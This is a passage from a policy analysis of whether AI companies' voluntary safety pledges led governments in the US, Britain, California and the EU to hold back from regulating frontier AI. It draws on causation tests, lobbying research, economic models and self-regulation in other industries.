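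The investment banks accepted voluntary supervision in Washington partly to escape compulsory supervision in Europe. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in California in 2025, in which voluntary agreements elsewhere would stand in for the state's own rules.

Unlike the other regulators, the FTC changed its advice because of a survey, without waiting for a catastrophe. It had told the industry in 1999 that it would measure progress, and it did so within a year. The White House set no such check on the 2023 AI commitments.

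But the FTC's method would be hard to apply to AI. Its staff could read any company's privacy policy online. To find out whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon, officials need access to the model, a great deal of expertise and a reliable test, and in 2023 governments had little of the three. Bank supervisors were also better placed because they had long experience of bank failures. When they lost faith in managers' judgment, they knew roughly what to demand instead, starting with more capital.

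AI companies may also have less reason to be cautious than the banks Greenspan mistakenly trusted. He had a sensible reason to expect caution, since a bank that takes reckless risks can wipe out its own shareholders. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid or spread a disease, most of the loss falls on people with no stake in the developer. Anthropic acknowledged this incentive problem in its first letter on SB 1047.

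These episodes suggest that admissions come late. Greenspan called his belief a mistake almost three years after he retired, and Turner and Whitaker each criticized an approach they had inherited. If AI follows the same pattern, the first clear admission may come from an official who took office after executives made their promises. These episodes cannot show how often self-regulation fails, because officials rarely testify about a voluntary program that worked.

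### What AI officials have said

Senators have expressed regret about trusting social media companies, but that was a different industry, and most of these senators wanted binding rules for AI. Officials who chose voluntary arrangements for AI have been more guarded.

Ben Buchanan defended the Biden administration's judgment by saying it had known in 2023 that pledges would not be enough. Unlike Cox's remark, his was not an admission that the government had trusted companies too much.

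Rishi Sunak moved the other way, from expecting binding requirements in 2023 to opposing regulation in 2025. His 2025 position predates the intrusions of 2026, so it does not show what he thinks now.

The closest Sunak's successors have come to admitting that self-regulation failed is a clause that ministers reportedly drafted in October 2026. It would let the government inspect AI companies without their permission, as the FSA could always inspect banks.

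## Whether the assurances caused governments to hold back

When the FTC advised against a general privacy law in 1999, its staff gave the industry's commitment to self-regulation as the reason. No official has tied a decision to an AI company's promise as plainly. Officials who held back from regulating AI mostly gave other reasons, or several at once, so the influence of the executives' assurances has to be inferred.

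### Four tests of causation

An assurance probably caused an official to hold back if:

1. the decision came after the assurance;
2. the official cited the assurance as a reason;
3. similar officials who had not received it acted differently;
4. no other reason is enough to explain the decision.

It is hard to find similar officials who had not heard the assurances, because the executives spoke to nearly every government that might have regulated them. The table gives the nearest comparison instead.

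| Decision | After the assurance? | Cited as a reason? | Nearest comparison | Other reasons enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes no licensing law, 2023–24 | Yes | No | EU legislators passed a law | Yes |
| White House accepts a promise on testing, July 2023 | Same time | Only as a first step | EU legislators passed a law | Probably |
| British white paper, March 2023 | No | No | None needed | Yes |
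| Sunak's government offers no bill, November 2023 | Partly: the policy was older | Yes | EU legislators passed a law | Probably |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Yes | No | Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025 | Yes |
| Labour postpones its bill, 2025 | Yes | No | New York passed a law | Yes |
| Trump prefers an accord to a law, September 2026 | No | Yes | California and New York had laws | Yes |

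No case passes every test, but Britain after the Bletchley summit comes closest. Michelle Donelan cited the testing agreement when she explained what her government was doing instead of introducing a bill, and three months later ministers said they would legislate only if they lost confidence in voluntary measures. But Sunak had already said he opposed early regulation on principle.

Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another a year later. The companies' pledges were in place both times, so they cannot have been the deciding factor, though the bill he signed was much narrower.

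Experiments have the control group that these cases lack, though the best ones concern the environment. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

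The White House pledge of July 2023 roughly met that condition, and the 2026 accord, which did not include Microsoft and Amazon, met it less well. Malhotra suggests in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies may regulate themselves to signal that they are solving the problem and that stricter rules are unnecessary. The experiments make it plausible that the AI pledges had this effect on some officials, but they cannot show that it happened, because a governor deciding on a real bill hears many other arguments. A pledge can also strengthen the case for regulation, as when Blumenthal treated the White House commitments as proof that a law would be feasible.

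### The rival explanations

Deadlock in Congress explains much of Washington's inaction. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). None had become a licensing or testing law for frontier models. State legislators of both parties have complained about the deadlock. Wiener, a Democrat, complained of Congress's "continuing paralysis" in his statement on the veto, published by the California State Senate. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, told a panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, Keith reported.

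The industry has not got what it wanted from Congress either. In the year to November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) put it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium on state laws, though any who fully trusted the companies could have voted for it. The Democrats' new majorities may not end the deadlock. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

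Deadlock does not explain the other cases, though. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, and British governments with majorities in the Commons could have passed a bill.

Fear of China mattered most at the federal level. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, Leach (2026) quotes Nvidia's William Dally on the need to preserve the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Congress therefore heard that rules might let China win, but also that they might make America more like China. Senator Coons voiced concern about AI built to reinforce the Chinese system but still supported some regulation, later sponsoring whistleblower protections for AI workers.

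Hopes for growth better fit the decisions of Newsom and the Labour government. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom praised the state's AI companies as "pioneers" before raising any objection to the bill. Labour ministers reportedly feared making Britain less attractive to such companies. According to Broadband Breakfast, the industry trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but an official could believe it without believing a company's assurances about its safety tests.

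Newsom and Sunak both cited uncertainty about the technology as a reason for holding back. This reason is harder to separate from the assurances, because officials who know little about a model depend more on its developer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognize their own ignorance and seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The article uses this to warn against hasty regulation, since the same companies might shape the rules, but the warning could apply equally to hasty decisions not to regulate.

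Some calls to wait for better evidence also came from people with commercial interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 proposal for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the proposal did not disclose. They included a vice president at Meta and Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the start-up World Labs. Li had criticized SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* noted, and Newsom then chose her to help lead his expert group. An affiliation does not make an argument wrong, and Li's group later helped Wiener's case for SB 53.

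Doubts about state authority weighed more after Trump returned to office. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's case shows that a state can give up binding rules under legal pressure without receiving any assurances. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same month despite CCIA's request for a veto, and Newsom had explicitly rejected the argument that only the federal government should act.

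Biden's reporting requirement ended because the government changed. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary cooperation also depends on political continuity. Wang and colleagues noted that the companies' pledges outlasted Biden's order, at least on paper. In Britain, the policy survived a change of party and two changes of prime minister, so changes of government explain little there.

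In June 2026 the Trump administration halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The administration had evidently not accepted every developer's assurances about safety, even if it disliked general rules. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports a complaint by the policy analyst Gregory Allen that federal AI policy consisted of something like letters to single companies and lacked rules that applied consistently to everyone.

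### Research on industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed early study. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American, European and British think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

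| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical expertise or fame |
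| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

One interviewee said that two sets of safety pledges, the White House commitments and Anthropic's safety framework, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another said that companies selectively shared examples of responsible conduct, partly to suggest that officials had less need to intervene, which is close to giving an assurance. The interviewees also described companies' access to policymakers. One recalled that Schumer's top aide had gone to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI Insight Forum.

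Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that future rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Wei and colleagues also cautioned that self-regulation can be beneficial. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how many decisions it changed. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047.

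Leach looked for industry influence on senators by coding 15 hours of testimony. She found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that it is tied to American values and rivalry with other countries. Senators dropped some of the witnesses' caveats. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

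Her evidence of shared language is convincing, but she infers too much from it about policy, because a senator can share the industry's optimism without accepting the rules it prefers. She describes Blumenthal as unwilling to consider regulation that would slow the technology or limit the companies' power. Yet within two months of the July hearing she quotes, he and Hawley proposed licenses that an independent body could refuse to grant.

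In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles published around the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were efforts to shape the debate and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing law, and the argument that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call capture an "emergency", but they say their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. News articles would be a poor sample for measuring either, because reporters write about conflicts and rarely about meetings that changed nothing.

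Lobbying figures are more precise but are weaker evidence of persuasion. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying of all kinds, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that six of the largest AI and technology companies had 307 lobbyists between them that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

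Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The company figures in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026) add up to $5.8 million. The totals may differ because of how outside lobbying firms were counted, but both sources show a steep rise.

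Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors strict regulation, told the Financial Times that the lack of hard rules was a result of this lobbying. The timing only partly supports her, because the record sums of 2026 cannot explain decisions officials made in 2023 and 2024. Lobbying was already growing then, however. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, with industry employing 85% of them. Companies also spend more when they expect regulation, so high spending may be a response to the threat of rules as well as a reason there are none. The companies do not all want the same thing, and Kak herself said that the industry had lost its fight in Congress against state laws.

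### Why the European Union legislated anyway

European officials heard much the same assurances. OpenAI described its safeguards to the European Commission in 2022, and Altman toured European capitals in 2023. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

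The main difference was that the EU already had a bill. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so companies had to persuade legislators to take duties out of a law that was going to pass in some form. In Washington and London, companies benefited if officials did nothing. The EU also risked less by regulating, since most frontier developers were foreign and wanted access to its market.

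Some European governments with AI companies of their own to protect behaved more like Sunak. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models, with no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023). Companies would be bound by the rules they signed, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both developed such models and opposed strict duties. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have benefited it.

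The European Parliament had already voted for binding duties on these developers and refused to drop those duties. The three governments wanted the rest of the Act, so they had to compromise with the Parliament. An American bill, by contrast, can fail because one chamber ignores it.

Company pledges influenced the form of the European rules more than their legal force. The Act lets developers show compliance through a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with industry participation and published in July 2025. Under the code, signatories are expected to write a safety and security framework for the most capable models, much like the ones companies had promised at Seoul. Companies also influenced the code's details. Birhane and colleagues complain that successive drafts weakened it until human rights protections became optional.

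The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign, as Meta must after refusing in 2025. The Commission takes the same approach to marking AI-generated content, with a voluntary code that supplements what it calls "legal obligations" (quoted in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*). The White House pledges had no similar legal backing after Trump revoked Biden's order.

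The European case shows that officials can legislate despite hearing assurances. Assurances may still have had an effect elsewhere, because a promise that cannot stop a nearly finished bill may be enough to keep a government from starting one.

### Persuasion, cover and arguments for opponents

An assurance can persuade an official to hold back, or give a public justification to one who has already decided to. It can also give a bill's opponents an argument, whatever the official in charge believes.

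Officials praise the companies whether the assurances persuaded them or only gave them political cover, so the two are hard to tell apart. How an official reacts to a broken promise is a better guide, because one who relied on the promise should reconsider, while one who only wanted cover has little reason to.

Trump's accord looks like cover, and one can be fairly confident of this because his policy was twenty months older.

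The evidence for Britain is more mixed. The Downing Street meeting of May 2023 probably helped Sunak defend a white paper he had already published. By November the companies' promise of access seems to have partly persuaded his ministers, since they built AISI around it. Confidence in this is moderate. Ministers reportedly sought compulsory inspection powers in October 2026, after the summer's failures. That is consistent with earlier reliance on the companies' consent, but these ministers belonged to a different government. Sunak probably would not have legislated even without the promise.

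Given the surviving letters from OpenAI and the business coalition, the pledges almost certainly gave opponents of California's SB 1047 an argument. That argument probably did not decide the veto. The coalition also had other ways to reach Newsom. Many AI developers had spent a year lobbying alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

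AI executives may have persuaded the White House in 2023 to accept a promise on testing when it could have asked Congress for a rule. Confidence in this is low because the drafts and internal discussions are not public and officials were already preparing an executive order. There is no good evidence that assurances played any of the three roles in the postponement of Labour's bill.

There is also little evidence that the assurances caused Congress to hold back. In the clearest recorded use of them there, Senator Blumenthal was arguing for a law. Some senators may still have privately found them a convenient reason to wait.

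## Whether relying on the assurances was reasonable

Sunak's ministers probably relied in part on the companies' promise of access to unreleased models, and the Biden White House may have relied on the companies' promise of testing. A fair standard for judging both is what officials knew, or could easily have found out, when they made their decisions. It would be unfair to judge them by the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody could have foreseen in 2023.

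### Four questions an official could have asked

An official had good grounds to rely on an assurance if the answers to these questions were mostly yes:

1. Was the promise specific enough for a breach to be obvious?
2. Could someone outside the company check it?
3. Did the speaker have a reason to keep it once that became expensive?
4. Did the official have a fallback if the company broke it?

A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another. An official who can impose a rule within weeks can reasonably accept a vague promise, but one without that power needs a promise that someone can check before a failure does serious harm.

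| Assurance | Specific? | Could outsiders check it? | Reason to keep it? | Fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | Partly: testing, but no stated amount | No | Some: senators were discussing licenses | No AI statute |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Partly | Partly | Some: an order and several bills were in preparation | Existing presidential powers |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | No published text | AISI could, but the public could not | Little: ministers had ruled out an early law | None ready |
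| OpenAI's reply to senators, July 2024 | A percentage with at least two meanings | No | Mainly fear of bad publicity | None |
| Pledges cited against SB 1047, August–September 2024 | Partly | Partly | Some: the bill itself | Another bill the next year |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes on hacking, no on audits | Only an auditor the company hires | Little from Washington, more from states and lawsuits | State laws, which Trump opposed |

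There is no good evidence that the British white paper of March 2023 or Labour's postponement of its bill was based on an assurance, so neither raises the question of whether reliance was reasonable. Most of the senators who heard Altman in 2023 did not rely on him either. Doing so would have been unwise, since they had no way to check what he said about testing.

The 2023 White House does best on the test. Officials had the assurances in writing and were preparing an executive order under powers they already held. They were weakest on checking whether the companies complied. Wang and colleagues recount that a year after the signing, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. By then, nobody had comprehensively evaluated the companies' compliance.

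At Bletchley, companies promised access to the government itself, so AISI would know within months whether a company had handed over a model. Ministers could therefore expect an early warning if the promise failed, but they had not decided how they would respond. When Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four developers had not given early access, ministers had no bill ready. Accepting the promise was reasonable in November 2023. Citing it in answering Parliament's question about legislation was harder to justify, and continuing to rely on it after April 2024 was harder still.

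Newsom does not seem to have relied on the pledges when he vetoed SB 1047. Relying on them would have been less excusable for him than for the White House a year earlier, because the head of Anthropic had just written to him that nobody could verify the companies' safety plans.

Relying on the assurances was least reasonable in the case of Trump's accord, because several of the signatories' safeguards had publicly failed that summer and his administration was trying to remove the state laws that might have served as a fallback.

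### The economics of a promise made under threat

Economists have studied voluntary promises mostly in environmental policy, where companies often agree to cut pollution to avoid legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a bargain between a regulator and a polluter when legislators might pass a law.

If the company refuses a deal, there is some probability *p* that legislators will act. A company that cares only about its expected costs will therefore accept a voluntary program if

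cost of the program ≤ *p* × cost of the law.

Suppose a law would cost the company $100 million. If the law has a 60% chance of passing, the company should be willing to spend up to $60 million on a voluntary program. If the chance falls to 10%, that limit falls to $10 million.

Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, there is always a deal that benefits both sides, partly because a voluntary program can be more flexible and cheaper to run. But the deal generally prevents more pollution when a law is more likely. If a law is likely enough, the deal may prevent the ideal amount.

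*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can discourage people from campaigning for a law by cleaning up voluntarily, since organizing a campaign takes time and money. In American data on toxic chemicals, companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater. A self-serving promise can therefore do good, but companies only have to offer enough to stop the campaign, which may be less than the law would have required.

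These models mostly take it for granted that a company keeps its side of the deal. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption because almost no such agreement is legally binding. In his model, the regulator can punish a broken promise only by asking the legislature for a law afterwards. The company also lobbies to weaken any law. It keeps its promise only if

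cost of keeping it ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the company cares about future costs. Suppose the law would cost 60 and the lobbying 10. A patient company with a δ of 0.8 would keep a promise that cost up to 56. An impatient one with a δ of 0.4 would keep it only if it cost 28 or less. Such a company might even sign a promise it had no intention of keeping, just to postpone the law.

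In Glachant's model, lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But it also makes the punishment for breaking the agreement milder, so companies are less likely to comply. Glachant found that either a law or an agreement could work better, depending on how easily lobbyists sway the legislature and how patient the company is. When the legislature is hard to sway, agreements work better than laws if the company is patient and worse if it is impatient.

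AI companies have reason to be impatient, because a developer that delays a release to finish its tests may lose customers this month, while a law might arrive in two years or never. Glachant also assumes that the regulator can get the legislature to pass some law after a breach, which no president could count on from Congress.

The theory predicts that companies will promise less when the threat of a law recedes. Events since January 2025 partly fit this prediction. After Trump revoked the reporting requirement, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the 2026 accord's wording on future law was weaker than that of the 2023 commitments. Competition among developers could also explain both changes. The theory further suggests that federal preemption of state laws, without a federal law to replace them, would remove most of the threat that gives the companies' promises their value.

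One company may also leave the effort to others. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation can prevent an agreement among several polluters. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, however, Dawson and Segerson (2000) found that if an industry would face a tax for missing a collective target, some companies would still have reason to join even though others would not. Such partial participation helps much less with catastrophic risks from AI than with pollution, because one factory's extra cuts can offset another's failure, while careful testing at five AI companies does not undo a disaster caused by a sixth.

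### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry is the best-studied example. The whole industry's reputation suffered after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. Members had to run certain programs but chose how much pollution to cut. A company could satisfy the clause on reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. When King and Lenox examined the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

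The study covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories must report their toxic releases. It weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit. This showed whether a company was dirtier or cleaner than expected, and whether it was improving.

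Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. This result weakened when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, because few companies joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in this way, fell by almost half over the decade, so an official who looked only at the total could easily have concluded that self-regulation was working.

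Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this comparison could still mislead. If companies with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, the program will look worse than it is. So they used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, but it should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up another, though they ran statistical checks for that.

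Their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce pollution, relative to their size, any more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, roughly as much as the industry normally cut in a year. Two studies using different methods thus found that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner in its first decade.

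The association later required outside certification, starting in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a reason for caution about the 2026 accord, which depends heavily on outside auditors.

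Self-regulation seems to have gone much better in American nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, which hardly competed with one another. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can shut down a model in the same way.

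British efforts to reduce salt in food show how much the terms of a voluntary program matter. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency published salt targets for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in products and tested urine samples from the public to measure how much salt people were eating. Companies did not have to comply, yet the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% between 2004 and 2011, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*.

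In 2011 the government gave the food industry more freedom to set and monitor its own targets under a new partnership, the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, compared trends in salt intake before and after the change and used them to simulate the population's health. They projected that continuing the deal unchanged from 2019 to 2025 could lead to about 26,000 additional cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer. These are a model's estimates, and companies may have made the easiest salt cuts first. But the deal and the earlier program were both voluntary, and the main difference was who set the targets and measured the results.

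A wider comparison of environmental programs in the United States, Europe and Japan found effects ranging from nothing to 28%, and typically about 5% for energy and climate programs. Resources (2007), a magazine article the comparison's editors drew from their book *Reality Check*, concluded that voluntary programs make sense when a law lacks support or will take a long time, but are hard to recommend where officials want "major changes in behavior". The program with the largest effect, an American one on toxic chemicals called 33/50, is also the most disputed. A later study that excluded two chemicals already under international control found that participants' emissions had risen.

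King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to report their emissions. They wrote that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI was Biden's reporting requirement, though companies reported to the government and not to the public.

### Pledges or a law: an illustrative calculation

Even an unreliable pledge may prevent more harm than a good bill that never passes. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this choice.

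Suppose full compliance with good safety rules would avert 100 units of harm a year, and officials are planning for five years. Companies can start carrying out pledges immediately, but the pledges avert only half as much harm, or 250 units over the five years. A law takes effect after two years, and companies then comply at a rate of 90% for the remaining three. This averts 270 units if the law passes and none if it fails, so its expected value is 270 units times its chance of passing.

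| | Pledges achieve 50% | Pledges achieve 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges alone | 250 | 100 |
| Law alone, with chance *p* of passing | 270*p* | 270*p* |
| Law alone is better if *p* exceeds | About 93% | About 37% |
| Both together | 250 + 120*p* | 100 + 210*p* |
| Both together, if *p* is 50% | 310 | 205 |

An official choosing between pledges and a law in 2023 would have needed to be almost certain that the law would pass to justify refusing pledges that prevented half the harm. If the pledges prevented only a fifth of it, a law with a 40% chance of passing would have been the better choice. Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories an average score close to half, but that score measures the evidence companies published, which may have little to do with how much harm the pledges prevented.

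The law compares better over ten years. With the same two-year delay, the thresholds fall from 93% to about 69%, and from 37% to about 28%. Companies may also do less to keep their pledges over time. If they did half the job for two years and a fifth of it afterwards, the law would need about a 59% chance for it to be the better option over the original five years.

Officials can mostly avoid choosing between pledges and a binding law by pursuing both. The pledges do some good for the first two years, and they continue if the law fails. As long as the pledges do not affect the law's chances, pursuing both is better than pursuing either alone.

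Pledges may well affect a law's chance of passing, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest. Suppose a law had a 60% chance of passing without any pledges, giving it an expected value of 162 units. If pledges do half the job, they are worth having even if they reduce that chance to zero. If they do only a fifth of the job, officials should refuse them if they would push the chance below about 30%.

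The calculation also treats harm as accumulating steadily, which fits minor misuse better than a single catastrophe. If the company that ignores its pledge is also the one most likely to cause the disaster, pledges that seem half effective on average could prevent far less than half the danger.

### Arguments for and against trusting the companies

The best defense of officials in 2023 is that they had no faster option. This is a good reason to accept a pledge but not to rely on it alone, because an official can accept a company's promise and ask for a law in the same week. Biden's officials did something close to this when they announced an executive order alongside the commitments.

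Defenders can reply that a law written in 2023 would probably have been bad, because governments had so little expertise. Like Sunak's version, this is a convincing argument against detailed technical standards but not against a duty to report tests and accidents. Biden's order created such a duty for testing, but a statute would have been harder for Trump to undo.

Officials also learned from the companies' cooperation, since AISI built up its expertise by testing models that developers shared voluntarily. Developers might have been less open with an inspector that had legal powers, because it could punish them, or more open, because they could not refuse it.

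Critics point out that the executives had a great deal of money at stake. That does not make their promises false, and AI companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, including lawsuits and damage to a reputation they partly share. Chemical companies also worried about their shared reputation after Bhopal, but King and Lenox saw a weakness in this motive. A fishing community that overfishes loses its livelihood, whereas a polluting industry suffers mainly if the public notices, so it can protect itself by influencing public opinion without reducing its pollution.

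The precedent of social media, which several senators raised in 2023, also makes the officials' reliance on the assurances look less reasonable. Blumenthal later complained that technology companies always favor some other regulation. That is a fair reply to the argument that Altman was different because he asked for licenses, especially since he dropped his support for licensing two years later. More importantly, officials knew that Congress had let social media companies break their promises for years without passing a general law, so they had reason to doubt that companies would take a threat of regulation seriously.

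Some of the promises became law, most clearly in SB 53, which supports the view that pledges can serve as a first draft of legislation. But opponents of the stronger SB 1047 had used the same pledges to argue for a veto, and the July 2023 pledges have not led to any federal statute.

On balance, it was reasonable to accept the promises in 2023, when officials had little evidence against the companies and no quick alternative. But they attached too few conditions. They could have asked for regular public reports, or set a date for reviewing the results, without slowing anything down. By the summer of 2024, officials knew about AISI's lack of access and the hurried tests of GPT-4o, so relying on unverified promises had become difficult to defend, and by September 2026 it was unreasonable.

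### Making it safer to wait

Officials will sometimes have to hold back from regulating because a legislature is deadlocked or nobody yet knows what to require. Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, concluded from the economic literature that voluntary approaches can work in some settings if officials design them carefully, and are unlikely to work otherwise. Four changes would help with AI.

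Companies could publish every promise they make. The Bletchley dispute would have been much shorter if someone had written down who agreed to what. The Seoul commitments recorded this in writing for safety frameworks in 2024, and SB 53 went further by requiring large developers in California to publish and follow their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act requires published safety protocols from January 2027.

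Outsiders could check the results. King and Lenox argued that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and impose penalties. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has passed laws on certifying evaluators and registering auditors. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits nationally. In Britain, AISI would have the access it needs if Parliament approved the inspection powers that ministers reportedly sought in October 2026. Certification had disappointing results in the chemical industry, which suggests that audits need to be backed by penalties.

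Legislators could also set a deadline after which binding rules apply automatically. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) models a policy of this kind for farmers whose land pollutes rivers and lakes. The regulator offers to share the cost of voluntary measures, and imposes controls or taxes if water quality misses a target announced in advance. For AI, Parliament could pass a law giving AISI the right to test models before release, starting in eighteen months, and let ministers suspend it only if every major developer had already given access. This would raise *p*, the probability of legislation in Segerson and Miceli's model, almost to one, because legislators would have to act to stop the law, whereas without a deadline they can prevent one by doing nothing.

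Denmark did something similar with energy. Companies that signed efficiency agreements got back most or all of a carbon tax, but had to repay the rebate if they broke the agreements. Resources put the savings at between 2% and 8%, so even a well-designed threat may have modest effects. Neither Congress nor Parliament has enacted an automatic deadline for frontier models. Britain's conditions of February 2024 came closest, but ministers set neither a target nor a date.

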